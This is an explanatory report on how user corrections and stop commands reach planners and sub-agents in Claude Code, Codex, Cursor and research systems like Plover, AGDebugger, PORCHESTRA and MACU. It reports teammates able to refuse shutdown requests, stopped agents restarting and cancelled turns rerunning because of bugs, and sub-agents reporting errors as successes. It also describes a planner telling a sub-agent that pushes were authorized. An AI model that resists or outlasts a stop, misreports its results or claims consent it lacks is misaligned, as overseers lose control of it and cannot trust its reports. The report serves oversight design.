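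How the agents treat a correction therefore depends on where the user types it. Sub-agents treat a correction relayed by the planner as direction for their tasks, but the planner treats one relayed by a sub-agent as an unconfirmed claim. Users who want the whole team to follow a correction they gave to a sub-agent can repeat it at the main prompt. The planner may not need to receive every correction, since some concern only one sub-agent's work.

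If the user answers a sub-agent's permission request with a choice that lasts for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the planner. Permitting B to run a certain command could therefore permit C to run it as well, but the instruction about net revenue that the user gave B still applies only to B.

### Agent teams

Claude Code has a second way to run several agents, called agent teams, in which the agents can talk to each other. On 24 October 2026, Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* described the feature as experimental and off by default. The planner is called the lead, and each sub-agent is a teammate with its own full Claude Code session.

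Each agent has a mailbox, which is a file on the user's computer. Any teammate can write to any other by name, and the harness delivers the message without involving the lead. An agent can't write to everyone at once, so it has to send five messages to pass a correction to five others. The harness reports a message as sent only if it has written it to the recipient's mailbox, so the report doesn't confirm that the recipient has changed what it is doing.

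The user can open a teammate's session and type to it without going through the lead. Pressing Escape interrupts the teammate's current turn, and pressing x stops the teammate. Anthropic presents direct messaging as a way to redirect a teammate's approach, but again doesn't mention sending the lead a copy. When the teammate finishes, the harness sends the lead a notification with the teammate's final answer.

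Agents that have the necessary tools also share a list of tasks, each marked as pending, in progress or completed. A task can depend on others, and no teammate can claim it until those are complete. In the sales report, the lead could add a task for collecting returns and discounts and make a new version of the analysis depend on it, so that B couldn't claim the analysis too early. The list only controls the order of work, so it wouldn't withdraw a paragraph that B had already written. Teammates also sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it.

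Developers can attach a program to the task list that runs whenever a teammate tries to mark a task as completed. The program can refuse the change and send back feedback. This is one way to enforce a correction without relying on any agent's memory, provided that someone updates the program when the user changes the task.

A teammate can start in read-only mode and submit a plan to the lead before making changes. The harness approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without review, so waiting for a plan gives the user less control than a review by the lead would. Ordinary permission requests still apply to the edits and commands that follow.

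In a team, the user can also ask the lead to shut a teammate down. The lead sends the teammate a request, which it can accept or refuse with an explanation. If it accepts, it still finishes its current model call or tool call before shutting down. The option to refuse could save useful work when the lead has misjudged the situation, but stopping the teammate directly is a better way to prevent it from sending an email.

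It's unclear whether the lead can restart a teammate that the user stopped. When the lead messages a teammate that is no longer running in the main terminal, the harness restarts it with any saved conversation and gives it the message as its next prompt. The harness doesn't do this for ordinary sub-agents that the user stopped, but the documentation for teams mentions no such exception.

A user may also have a team without having asked for one. Once the feature is on, a sub-agent normally starts as a teammate if the planner gives it a name in an interactive session, and the planner may do so on its own initiative.

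The rules about authority are similar to those for ordinary sub-agents. The harness identifies each message to its recipient as coming from another Claude session, not from the user. A teammate can't give consent on the user's behalf or get around a refusal by asking another teammate to perform the refused action. In auto mode, a classifier takes over many permission decisions from the user. The classifier also reviews each message between agents and can block its delivery, so a correction passed between teammates has one more point at which it can fail.

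### Messages that went astray and stops that didn't last

These rules haven't always worked as intended. In late June 2026, the release notes in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.191* listed a fix for background agents that started running again after the user had stopped them. From that version on, stopping an agent from the tasks panel was supposed to be permanent.

A week later, on 2 July, Anthropic fixed another way a stop could fail. If the harness restarted a background agent at the same moment as the user's stop command, the restart silently undid the stop. The next version fixed a fault that made Claude Code rerun cancelled turns, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026). For a user who had cancelled a turn to prevent an action, a rerun would be worse than an undelivered message.

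The 2 July release also addressed corrections that went to the wrong agent. Previously, if a sub-agent named "analyst" finished and the planner started another with the same name, a message meant for the first went to the second without warning. The harness now records which agent a name referred to earlier in the conversation. If the name now refers to a different agent, the harness blocks the message and reports to the planner which agent the name reaches. The planner can still reach the first agent by ID while that agent is running.

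Another fault was that a sub-agent stopped by an error, such as a usage limit, could report the error to the planner as a successful result. A planner that had just passed on a correction might then have treated the correction as done. Since July, the planner has received the error instead.

Version 2.1.304 later fixed a bug in which a sub-agent could lose the record of its most recent work if the planner messaged or resumed it right after it finished. Before the fix, if B had just rewritten its analysis, it might have received the next correction with no record of the rewrite.

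The notes show that ordinary software errors can make an agent disregard a correction, even when the model hasn't failed. It's unclear from the notes how many users encountered these faults.

### Codex

In OpenAI's Codex, a user who corrects the main agent can choose when the message arrives. *Codex CLI TUI Shortcuts and Slash Commands* (Vaughan, April 2026) reports that pressing Enter adds new instructions to the running turn, while Tab holds them for the next one. OpenAI's guide, *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, confirmed in May that Tab queues a command this way.

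The documented way to reach a sub-agent is through the planner. On 17 June 2026, OpenAI said that Codex routes follow-up instructions. Users can also open a sub-agent's thread with the command /agent, but OpenAI didn't explain what happens to a correction typed there, or whether the main agent receives a copy.

If the user follows the documented route, the planner always has the correction, which avoids the problem of a sub-agent's unconfirmed claim. But the user then depends on the planner to choose the right sub-agent and pass on the message accurately.

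In Codex, as in Claude Code, changes to settings can reach sub-agents even when changes to instructions don't. If the user changes the permissions during a session, Codex applies the change to each sub-agent it starts afterward, even if that sub-agent's own configuration file has a different setting. OpenAI described no similar mechanism for a change to the task.

In OpenAI's programming interface for multi-agent work, as of 22 November 2026, a planner had separate tools for sending a message, assigning more work and interrupting. A plain message joins the recipient's queue without starting a new turn, so a correction sent this way to a sub-agent that has finished would stay in the queue. The planner has to use the tool for assigning more work instead, which starts or resumes the recipient's turn. In Claude Code, the planner uses SendMessage both to send a message and to assign more work.

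Interrupting another agent ends its current turn but keeps its context. Another tool lists all the agents with their status and the last task message each one received. After a correction, a planner could use this list to find sub-agents whose latest instructions are out of date, though a sub-agent that learned of the correction another way could still appear out of date.

Developers have only a partial record for checking whether a planner passed on a correction. OpenAI's related Agents API, as described on 27 October 2026, reports each time the planner sends a message to a sub-agent, but OpenAI warns that these reports can omit the message's content. To compare the user's words with the planner's version, a developer may have to look up the sub-agent's saved history.

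### Cursor

The most informative accounts for Cursor, another coding tool, are staff replies to complaints on the company's forum. These replies describe individual faults rather than a full set of rules.

Kolev (2026), in *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, described using a May 2026 version of Claude Code to call a sub-agent by name with a one-line request to open pull requests (proposals to merge code changes). The planner expanded the request into a long message to the sub-agent with a list of files, detailed steps and, according to Kolev, outdated task lists. He complained that this confused the sub-agent and led it to ignore its own instructions.

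A staff member replied that the planner was following Cursor's instructions, which call for a detailed description with all the necessary context because the sub-agent can't see the user's message or the planner's earlier steps. The employee wondered whether the model was also at fault, since it sometimes ignored direct requests.

The planner would also rewrite a correction sent this way, and it could add old details from its own context that bring back the instruction the user wanted to replace. The delegation message in Kolev's report also told the sub-agent that "commits and pushes are authorized," because the user had asked for the pull requests. Anthropic's rules don't allow a sub-agent to treat a statement like this as the user's approval for a pending permission request. Cursor's staff didn't discuss how its sub-agents treat such statements.

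Cursor users may also find it hard to tell whether a sub-agent is still working. In the thread *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state*, users described sub-agents that were labelled "Stopped" while the planner waited for them. Staff explained that the label was usually wrong and the sub-agent was still running. One user had watched new files appear in the project the whole time. The thread is about a version from 30 July 2026 and was still active that autumn.

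Staff advised users not to interrupt or prompt the planner again in this situation, because doing so could start a duplicate sub-agent. A user who trusted the label and sent a corrected request might then have two sub-agents running, one still following the old instructions. In some cases the planner did wait forever, mostly for background sub-agents. For those cases, staff recommended running sub-agents in the foreground, so that each result came straight back to the planner.

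## Plover and AGDebugger: correcting the plan or the message record

A user who types a correction to a planner depends on the planner to interpret it and pass it on. Two research interfaces give people more control over this. Plover, from July 2026, shows the agent's plan and lets the user change steps it hasn't reached. AGDebugger, from March 2025, lets a developer rewrite a message that one agent sent to another and rerun the team from there. People made the corrections in the published tests of both, but Plover's involved only one person, who was one of its own authors, and AGDebugger's involved only 14.

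### How Plover changes a plan

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that operates ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a person would. It has a planner and one sub-agent, the executor, both based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The planner writes a list of steps, and the executor turns each step into clicks and keystrokes.

The plan P at time t has two parts, the completed steps C and the pending steps U. When a correction X arrives, the planner makes a new plan under one condition:

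Pₜ = (Cₜ, Uₜ)

Pₜ₊₁ = Update(Pₜ, Xₜ), with Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ

Under this condition, a correction can change the agent's future steps but not the record of its completed steps. If the executor has already typed a wrong number, the planner has to add a later step to replace it.

Users can correct the plan by writing guidance, such as "skip this step and go to export", or by drawing on a screenshot to show which button or cell they mean. They can also edit, add, delete and reorder the pending steps themselves.

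Suppose a form has two lists of suppliers, and the executor opens the archived one. The correction then works as follows:

1. The user circles the right list on the screenshot.
2. The interface works out a rectangle that encloses the marks and sends it to the planner with the screenshot.
3. The planner changes as little of the plan as it can. This may be one step, a short sequence, or everything still pending.
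4. The interface shows the proposed plan beside the current one, with a summary of the differences and of what the planner thinks the user wants.
5. Once the user approves, the executor continues with the new plan.

The fourth step lets the user catch a misreading before the executor acts on it. Plover can also propose a change without being asked. If the executor keeps repeating the same actions and the last three screenshots look alike, Plover marks the step as failed and suggests another approach.

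Venkatesan and colleagues developed this design after watching six people use an early prototype. All six found drawing more precise than words alone for pointing at something on the screen, but several didn't know what a drawing would do to the plan. One participant thought a proposed plan was a set of additions to the current one. Another wanted to change a single step without accepting the whole proposal. The researchers revised the interface but did not report a user study of the new version.

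### Testing the repairs

The main test of Plover used 38 tasks in browsers and office programs, all of which Sonnet 4.5 had failed in earlier published results. Without human help, Plover completed 12, partly completed 10 and failed 16. The paper's first author then reran the 26 tasks it had not fully completed and stepped in when something went wrong. This time Plover completed 17, partly completed 6 and failed 3. Each task needed about two interventions, each taking less than half a minute.

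The paper reports this as an improvement in 88% of cases, including six tasks that went from failure to partial success. It calls the result an upper bound because the person correcting the agent knew the system thoroughly.

The test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the corrections, because nobody reran the 26 tasks without intervening. Some might have gone better on a second attempt anyway. Plover had already completed 12 tasks that Sonnet had failed, and while its planning may explain some of these, chance probably played a part too. In three of the 17 full successes, the only repair listed is Plover's automatic replanning.

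The author also never changed the request, and intervened to bring the agent back to it. A user who writes "use net revenue, not gross" may instead be changing what counts as success.

In the paper's task-by-task results, written guidance and automatic replanning each played a part in 12 tasks, drawings in 10, and direct edits to the plan in only 6. The paper's outcome totals for these methods don't match its list of tasks, so it isn't possible to tell which method worked best.

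In two of the three tasks that still failed, the first plan was wrong and later steps built on the mistake. Small changes to the remaining steps couldn't repair this, and Venkatesan and colleagues suggest that users would have to intervene earlier, during planning. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) describes a spreadsheet planning tool that makes this easier by letting the user run only part of a plan, so they can check the first results before the agent builds on them.

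### When the user takes over the mouse

Plover also lets the user operate the computer directly. Venkatesan and colleagues acknowledge that these manual actions can affect the run but don't yet update the plan.

Suppose the executor has completed the step "select gross revenue" for the northern region, and the pending steps are to add a title and repeat the process for the south. The user takes over, switches the menu to net revenue, and hands back control. The screen shows net revenue, but the plan still records that the executor selected gross. Nothing in the plan prompts the planner to change the pending steps, so the northern table may get the title "Gross revenue" and the southern one may contain gross figures.

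The executor might notice the difference on the screen, but that wouldn't correct the plan. Even if the user then explains the change, the planner can't alter the completed step and can only put the new instruction into the pending ones. The user therefore has to make the correction twice, once on the screen and once in words. One participant in the early study wanted to take over because it would be faster, so people may well skip the explanation.

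According to *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), after a user takes control from Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites, Operator asks them to record what they changed before it continues. This gives the agent the missing information if the user remembers every change.

Software can also check for the changes automatically. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system in which the user edits the intended result instead of the steps. For each item, the interface shows the value the user wants, any value that must stay the same, and the value now on the screen. If someone changes the application during the run, TaskVM shows the conflict and prompts the user to settle it. In the revenue example, it could show that the value on the screen is "net" while the value in the task is still "gross".

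TaskVM also numbers each version of the task and discards any proposed action that belongs to an older version. This stops actions that the agent was still working out when a correction arrived, but it doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken.

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with a chat interface in a study with 37 people. Participants rated their control over the agent at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, but with each interface their corrections had produced the expected result by the end of the task in 18 of 35 scored cases. The agent's behavior came from recordings, so the study can't show which kind of correction a live agent would follow better.

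### How AGDebugger reruns a conversation

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for developers who want to find out why a team of agents failed. The test team had a planner, called the Orchestrator, and four sub-agents that browsed the web, read files, wrote code and ran it. The agents sent each other messages through a central queue.

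A developer can pause the team, let it process one message at a time, and send a new message to one agent or to all of them. The planner doesn't have to pass on a correction sent to all the agents, but the correction joins the end of the queue, so they process earlier messages first.

The developer can also change a message that an agent has already sent:

1. Before the team processes each message, AGDebugger saves the state of every agent. For the web agent, this includes the address of the current page and how far down it has scrolled.
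2. The developer finds an earlier message and edits its text.
3. AGDebugger returns all the agents to the state saved just before that message.
4. It puts the edited message in the queue, and the team continues from there.

The old run remains visible as a separate branch, so the developer can compare the two.

The recipient gets the edited text as an ordinary message from another agent. The reset removes the old version and the work that followed from it from the recipient's context. This could avoid a problem in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where agents did badly when withdrawn instructions remained in their context.

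However, anything written before the edited message stays. If a developer changes only the Orchestrator's instruction to one sub-agent, the user's original request still contains "gross revenue", and the Orchestrator may ask for gross revenue again in its next instruction. The Orchestrator may also have the old instruction in its history, because AGDebugger saves the agents' states after the sender has written the message. The paper doesn't explain whether an edit also changes the sender's copy.

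### What participants edited

All 14 participants worked with language models at Microsoft, as researchers or graduate students. They examined one or both of two runs in which the team of agents had given a wrong answer. One task was to find how many at bats a certain baseball player had in 1977, and the other was to find which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The runs contained 71 and 90 messages. The study used these tasks because the team consistently failed them.

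In the first part of the study, six people looked for the errors. Each spent 15 minutes on one run with AGDebugger and 15 minutes on the other with a reduced version that couldn't reset the agents. They described the errors equally well with both, although five of the six preferred the full version. With AGDebugger, they read for about ten minutes on average before trying an edit.

In the second part, eight other people each had 30 minutes to steer one of the failed runs to the right answer. Only two succeeded, even though all eight knew the answer and had a list of the errors found in the first part.

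They made 24 edits. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the web agent to sort a table by walks and read the first row. Five shortened an instruction, and five changed the plan. Nobody changed an agent's standing instructions or its model, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something.

Both successful participants edited messages near the start of the run. One told the team to solve the problem with code instead of searching the web, and the other simplified the plan for reading a web page. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less effect because the model may pay more attention to the many older messages in its context. Two successes are too few to establish this, but the failed repairs in Plover also suggest that an early mistake in the plan is hard to fix later.

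Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. The agents might not behave differently until several messages later, and the model's randomness could change the result even without an edit. No participant reran the original message several times for comparison. As with Plover, the participants were trying to complete the original request, and the runs they corrected had already ended.

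### Later tools

Later tools have extended parts of AGDebugger, an early system. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) lets developers pause a single coding agent and edit its prompts and tool calls. In a study with 12 people, it raised the success rate for finding bugs in the agent's program from 17% to 60%. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for running many agents at once. The user can interrupt an agent with a message or edit its task description, which the agent reviews at the end of its current turn. Eight people found information about past runs 38% faster with AgentGUI than with an existing tool.

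Both studies tested how well people understood what an agent had done, but not whether their corrections worked. The same is true of *DiLLS* (2026), a tool for diagnosing failures in teams of agents. Its participants suggested improvements but didn't have time to try them.

*DoVer* (2025) automates the experiments that AGDebugger's users did by hand. The software generates a hypothesis about what went wrong, changes the run at the suspected point of failure, and checks whether the result improves. This requires saved states, and adding them to existing teams of agents took considerable engineering work. Developers therefore can't assume that a product will let them return a whole team to an earlier state.

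### Correcting the sales report in each

Suppose the user asks for net revenue in the sales report after C has emailed the first manager. Neither Plover nor AGDebugger was tested on a case like this, but their designs suggest what would happen.

With a shared plan like Plover's, the user could ask for net revenue and check the changed steps for all three sub-agents before approving them. Every agent working from the plan would then have the correction. The finished steps would stay in the record, so the planner would have to add new steps to collect the returns and discounts, rewrite B's paragraphs and write to the first manager again. The team would lose no work, but if the planner left out one of these steps, the old result would remain.

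With AGDebugger, a developer could go back to the planner's message to A and change "gross" to "net". A would then start with the right instruction, and B would later get the right figures. But the reset would affect the whole team, so any useful work B or C had done since that message would disappear from their contexts, even work unrelated to revenue. Unlike the Revision Absorber, AGDebugger wouldn't try to make up for the email, and after the reset C would have no record of sending it, so C might email the first manager again without explaining that the earlier figures were wrong.

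AGDebugger also requires much more knowledge from the developer, who has to find the right message among dozens and know what its recipient can do. Some participants told the web agent to visit three sites before replying, but the agent could handle only one action per instruction.

A plan in plain language is easier to read, though Venkatesan and colleagues assume that users know roughly how to do the task themselves. A sensible-looking plan can still be incomplete. When Plover planned 25 tasks reconstructed from recordings, the executor could carry out 97% of the steps, but the plans covered an average of only 62% of the stages in the recordings. A user who checks each step separately could approve such a plan without noticing what is missing.

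## Two systems that revise sub-tasks while they run

Plover and AGDebugger depend on a person to notice a problem and correct it. In two other systems from 2026, the agents do this themselves. In PORCHESTRA, a sub-agent can pause its own work and ask the planner for a change. In MACU, the planner can cancel or rewrite sub-tasks as results come in. Unlike most of the experiments described so far, the tests of these systems used a planner and sub-agents. But the agents usually revise the work because of something they find while working, such as a missing tool or a blocked website, so the results are limited evidence of how well a team would follow a user who changes the request.

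### How a sub-agent asks for a change

*Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, from October 2026, presents PORCHESTRA. A sub-task runs as follows:

1. The planner starts a sub-agent with a goal, some context, a set of tools and a budget of steps, normally 30.
2. At each step, the sub-agent either uses a tool or sends the planner a message. The message can submit a finished result, give up on the current approach, or ask for a revision.
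3. If the sub-agent asks for a revision, it pauses. Its message describes its progress, makes a specific request, and includes evidence copied from its tools' output.
4. The planner can change the sub-agent's goal, context, tools or budget, or end its work.
5. If the planner makes a change, the harness adds a record of it to the sub-agent's history, and the sub-agent continues from where it paused.

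For one test question, the system had to find the 2020 population of the island that the longest-lived vertebrate is named after, according to Wikipedia on 1 January 2021. The sub-agent identified the Greenland shark, but its search tools returned only later population figures. After 26 tool calls, it asked for access to old versions of the page. The planner gave it a tool for running code and an example of how to query Wikipedia's page history. The sub-agent found the figure, 56,081, with its next call.

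A planner that waits for final reports would usually learn of such a problem much later. Suppose a sub-agent works for H steps, a problem is equally likely to arise at any point, and the planner can act only at the end. If D is the delay between the problem and the planner's response, then

P(D ≤ δ) = δ/H, for δ ≤ H.

In a 30-step sub-task, the planner has a 10% chance of responding within three steps and responds after 15 steps on average. The same figures apply to a user's correction if the software holds it until the sub-agent finishes. PORCHESTRA allows a faster response but doesn't guarantee one, because the sub-agent first has to recognize that it needs help.

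### Do the requests help?

The researchers compared PORCHESTRA with several systems, including two whose planners wait for sub-agents to finish before changing anything. One of these, *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), defines each sub-agent by its instruction, context, tools and model, and its planner can choose all four for each new sub-agent. The other, Orchestra-o1, can run several sub-agents in parallel and uses their reports to plan the next round.

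The most relevant benchmark is GAIA2, in which agents use simulated email, calendar, shopping and other apps while new messages arrive. The test used 128 scenarios, 32 of which measure adaptability to changing requirements or information. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of all scenarios completed, and the second is the percentage for adaptability scenarios alone. The columns show which model the sub-agents used. Gemini 3 Flash was the planner in all three multi-agent systems.

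| System | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, no planner | 33.6 / 21.9 | 46.9 / 28.1 | 44.5 / 37.5 |
| AOrchestra | 39.8 / 25.0 | 39.8 / 18.8 | 43.0 / 24.1 |
| Orchestra-o1 | 34.4 / 25.0 | 43.8 / 25.0 | 43.8 / 25.0 |
| PORCHESTRA | 47.7 / 43.8 | 53.9 / 31.3 | 55.5 / 46.9 |

PORCHESTRA did best in every column, though with Gemini it beat a single agent on adaptability by only one scenario. Its lead over the best alternative was smaller on the other two benchmarks. It scored 2 to 8 percentage points higher on 165 web research questions and, with each model, solved just one more of 100 software repairs. The requests therefore seem to help most when circumstances change during the task.

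Some of the changes in GAIA2 are messages from a simulated user, so GAIA2 is the closest test of a correction that enters a team through a sub-agent. The sub-agent has to report any new message to the planner before taking another action that affects the apps. But the researchers don't separate the results for user messages from those for other events, such as emails from third parties.

In the detailed example, the change is an email. A user asked the agents to schedule an event with a guest, and to book a cab and notify some colleagues only if the guest confirmed within three minutes. PORCHESTRA's sub-agent consulted the planner about three emails as they arrived. The third was from the guest, and the planner told the sub-agent to check it and go ahead if she had confirmed. AOrchestra's first sub-agent waited, decided no confirmation had come, and finished. A second reached the same conclusion,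 so the team never booked the cab. The user had explained in advance what to do if the guest confirmed, so the example doesn't show how the planner would handle a user who changed their mind.

The researchers also tested whether the sub-agent should decide when to involve the planner. When they randomly removed a tool during a run, PORCHESTRA recovered in 92% of cases, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. However, an agent can easily notice that a tool has stopped working, whereas it can't discover from sales data that the user now prefers net revenue.

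The harness can instead call the planner every 5, 10 or 20 steps. More frequent calls improved the adaptability results, but they could disrupt the sub-agents' work and lower overall success. A harness that delivers user messages would cause less disruption, because it would need to interrupt only when the user had written something.

The researchers disabled each kind of revision in turn to see which mattered. Success on GAIA2 fell by 10.2 percentage points when the planner couldn't change the goal, 7.8 when it couldn't add context, 7.1 when it couldn't change the tools, and 6.3 when it couldn't extend the budget. The test used 128 scenarios, so the order of these four could be due to chance. Removing any part of the sub-agent's message also reduced success, and removing the evidence reduced it most. Without the evidence, the planner has to rely on the sub-agent's account of what happened,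 as a Claude Code planner does when a sub-agent reports a user's correction.

The requests didn't make the system more expensive overall. On GAIA2, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the sub-agent, PORCHESTRA cost about 10 cents per task, compared with 17 for AOrchestra and 16 for Orchestra-o1. The extra messages accounted for about one cent.

The requests can also help train a planner. In one run, the planner left 18 crime rates out of a delegation message, and the sub-agent had to ask for them. The researchers turned such omissions into training examples for a smaller planner, which had a success rate of 49.2% on GAIA2 with this feedback and 46.1% when trained only on successful runs. The method is meant to avoid treating the planner's original instruction as faulty when a revision was needed because the user changed the task.

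### A graph of dependent sub-tasks

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes MACU, which gives the planner more control over work in progress. Up to four sub-agents work at once, each on a separate virtual computer. The planner arranges their sub-tasks in a directed acyclic graph, meaning that the dependencies between them never form a loop. A sub-task can start once everything it depends on is complete, and the planner combines the results in a final step.

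The harness asks the planner to review the graph when a sub-agent finishes, when there is room to run another one, and at most once while a long sub-task is running. The planner can add new sub-tasks, but what it can do to an existing one depends on its state:

| State | What the planner can do |
|---|---|
| Pending | Change its instruction or dependencies, or remove it |
| Running | Cancel it, but not change its instruction |
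| Completed | Keep the result, but disconnect it from later steps or add a new sub-task that redoes the work |
| Cancelled | Change or remove it in a later review |

The planner can't send a new instruction to a sub-agent that is still working. When the sub-agent finishes, the planner can have it continue with a different instruction before it shuts down. To redirect it sooner, the planner has to cancel it and start another.

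Cancelling a sub-task doesn't cancel the ones that depend on it. The cancelled sub-task stays in the graph with a note in place of its result, and the harness treats the dependency as satisfied. The dependent sub-tasks can then start without the information they were supposed to receive, unless the planner changes them. If the planner also removes the cancelled sub-task from the graph, the same decision must rewire or remove every pending sub-task that depends on it, or the harness rejects the decision.

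The planner's instructions warn that cancelling a sub-task wastes the sub-agent's time and the work of setting up its computer, and that unfinished work doesn't count toward the final answer. They advise the planner to cancel a sub-task that keeps hitting the same error or has become unnecessary, but not one that is just slow.

MACU's planner can recover some of the loss by starting a replacement sub-agent on a copy of the previous one's computer, with its files and open pages. The replacement gets a new instruction and none of the previous sub-agent's context, whereas PORCHESTRA keeps a sub-agent's context when it revises a task. MACU's approach could help after a user's correction, because the replacement wouldn't have the old instruction to repeat.

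But the copied computer can preserve an old instruction in another form. In one published run, the planner first asked for dogs that get along with children and cats. Two later sub-agents took over a browser that was also filtering for dogs that get along with other dogs. The planner mentioned the extra filter in its instructions but didn't tell them to remove it.

### When one of four sub-tasks becomes unnecessary

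Suppose a planner uses the following invented graph to prepare a sales report in euros. The final step depends on sub-tasks 2, 3 and 4 because the planner's reply will list the exchange rates.

Sub-task 1 finishes first, and its spreadsheet shows that the company has already converted the figures to euros. Sub-task 2 is now unnecessary.

| Sub-task | Depends on | State | What the planner should do |
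|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Download regional sales | None | Completed | Leave it alone |
| 2. Look up exchange rates | None | Running | Cancel it |
| 3. Convert the figures and write the analysis | 1, 2 | Pending | Remove the link to 2 and the instruction to convert |
| 4. Find the managers' email addresses | None | Running | Leave it alone |
| Final step | 2, 3, 4 | Pending | Remove the link to 2 and the request to list the rates |

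If the planner only cancelled sub-task 2, sub-task 3 could start immediately with its old instruction. Its sub-agent might look up the exchange rates itself and convert figures that were already in euros. If sub-task 2 had still been pending, the planner could have removed it without wasting any work, but it would also have had to change sub-task 3 and the final step.

These changes also use part of a limited budget, normally ten units per run. It's unclear how much they would use. Koh and colleagues write that each edit uses one unit, which would make three here, but under the planner's instructions the whole decision uses one unit.

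### What the benchmarks measure

Koh and colleagues compared MACU with a single agent on four benchmarks of desktop and web tasks. The sub-agents and the single agent all used Qwen3.6-27B, and the planner was Claude Opus 4.6. The last two columns show how often the planner changed the graph and how the average number of steps in it grew.

| Benchmark | Success, one agent / MACU | Median minutes, one agent / MACU | Runs with a changed graph | Steps, start / end |
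|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8% / 48.5% | 26.6 / 21.4 | 45.7% | 2.3 / 2.9 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% / 55.6% | 18.5 / 33.6 | 68.0% | 2.1 / 4.3 |
| WebTailBench-v2 | 20.8% / 29.5% | 39.0 / 55.2 | 73.5% | 2.3 / 4.2 |
| Odysseys | 8.5% / 34.0% | 162.4 / 110.3 | 74.5% | 6.0 / 7.6 |

The gain was largest on Odysseys, whose long web tasks often split into independent parts. Most of that gain remained when Qwen was also the planner, with a success rate of 32.0%, so Opus's greater ability explains little of it. But dividing up the work could have helped even if the planner had never changed the graph.

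A smaller experiment tested replanning more directly on 36 desktop tasks, using a weaker model as the sub-agent. The team completed 10 tasks when the planner couldn't change its initial graph, 17 with a replanning budget of five, and 21 with a budget of ten. A larger budget also allows more attempts, which could explain some of the increase. Still, when both were given the same number of actions, up to 200, MACU solved more tasks than a single agent that could try up to eight times and stop as soon as the benchmark's grader reported success.

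Koh and colleagues don't report how often the planner cancelled a sub-task. The graphs grew on all four benchmarks, and on Online-Mind2Web they attribute the growth to retries. The results are therefore better evidence for retrying a failed sub-task than for withdrawing an instruction from a sub-agent that is following it successfully.

### Letting a user's correction in

Neither study tests how a user could correct the whole team, so the changes suggested here are analysis, not findings.

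In PORCHESTRA, the planner can revise a sub-agent only while that sub-agent is paused. If the user typed "use net revenue, not gross" to the planner, the harness would have to pause the sub-agent before its next step. If the user typed it to the sub-agent instead, GAIA2's rule for new messages would send it to the planner. The harness should then attach the user's exact words so the planner could tell a real correction from a sub-agent's claim.

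The planner would also need a different rule for interpreting the message. In GAIA2, it is instructed to treat the original request as permanent and later messages as additions. That works for "also send a copy to the finance team", but "use net revenue" has to replace part of the request. The sub-agent's history would also still contain the old instruction. For software repairs, PORCHESTRA's planner can replace a sub-agent while keeping its files, which might help after a large correction.

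PORCHESTRA runs only one sub-agent at a time, so a correction never has to reach others that are already working. A version with parallel sub-agents would need a rule for which sub-agents to inform.

MACU already runs sub-agents in parallel, but its harness would have to start a review of the graph when the user writes, without waiting for a sub-agent to finish. The harness would also have to update the original request, because the planner receives it at every review and again when writing the final answer. If the request stayed unchanged, the planner could return to gross revenue even after correcting every sub-task.

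The planner would then need to check completed work as well as running work. In the invented graph, sub-task 1 has already downloaded gross figures. The planner can't alter that result, so it would have to add a sub-task to collect net figures and connect the analysis to it. If the analysis was already running, the planner would have to cancel it, confirm that the old sub-agent and any others it had started had stopped, and then replace it. Sub-task 4 could continue, because the managers' addresses don't depend on the kind of revenue.

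A user's correction would also need its own budget, because MACU allows no further changes to the graph once the planner has used its ten units. If retries had used up those units, a later correction would not change the remaining sub-tasks.

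## Stopping a whole tree of agents

After a correction, a planner often has to stop a sub-agent before replacing it. If the old sub-agent keeps working, it may overwrite the new one's files or send an email the user no longer wants. It may also have started agents of its own, and the harness has to stop those too. When the user calls off the whole task, the harness has to stop the whole tree of agents, including the planner. This is difficult because software often reports a stop as soon as it accepts the request, while the work continues.

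### Waiting for the next check

Most cancellation in software is cooperative, meaning that the harness sets a flag and the running code stops when it next checks that flag. A tool that checks only after each download will finish the current download before it stops. Forcing the code to stop is quicker. MACU's harness does this by killing the cancelled sub-agent's process, according to Koh and colleagues. But the sub-agent then has no chance to clean up, and a request it has already sent to a website may still go through.

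The documentation for Restate, a platform for long-running programs, shows how a cooperative stop can travel down a tree. In its example, a user sends a coding agent a new message while the agent is still working on an earlier one:

1. The program that manages the session cancels the running task, and Restate passes the cancellation on to any tasks that this one has started.
2. Each task gets an error at its next durable step, which is a step whose result Restate saves. The task can then clean up and notify the managing program before it ends.
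3. The managing program waits for the cancelled task to finish its cleanup.
4. It starts a new task with the conversation so far and the new message.

The wait prevents the old task from interfering with its replacement. Restate also handles a session's messages one at a time, so two quick corrections can't each start a replacement. However, a task running between two durable steps doesn't get the error until it reaches the next step.

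Some tools can't receive a cancellation signal. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that passes the signal only to tools that support it, so other tools may run until they finish.

The harness has even less control over work on another company's computers. Two common standards for such work are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent give a task to another. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that both treat cancellation as cooperative. Under A2A, the remote agent only has to attempt to cancel, and under MCP, a task's recorded status may lag behind the work itself. Zhu and Wang consider this unavoidable, since the remote work may already have passed the point where it can be stopped. A reply accepting the cancellation therefore doesn't show that the work has ended.

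### A child that starts during the stop

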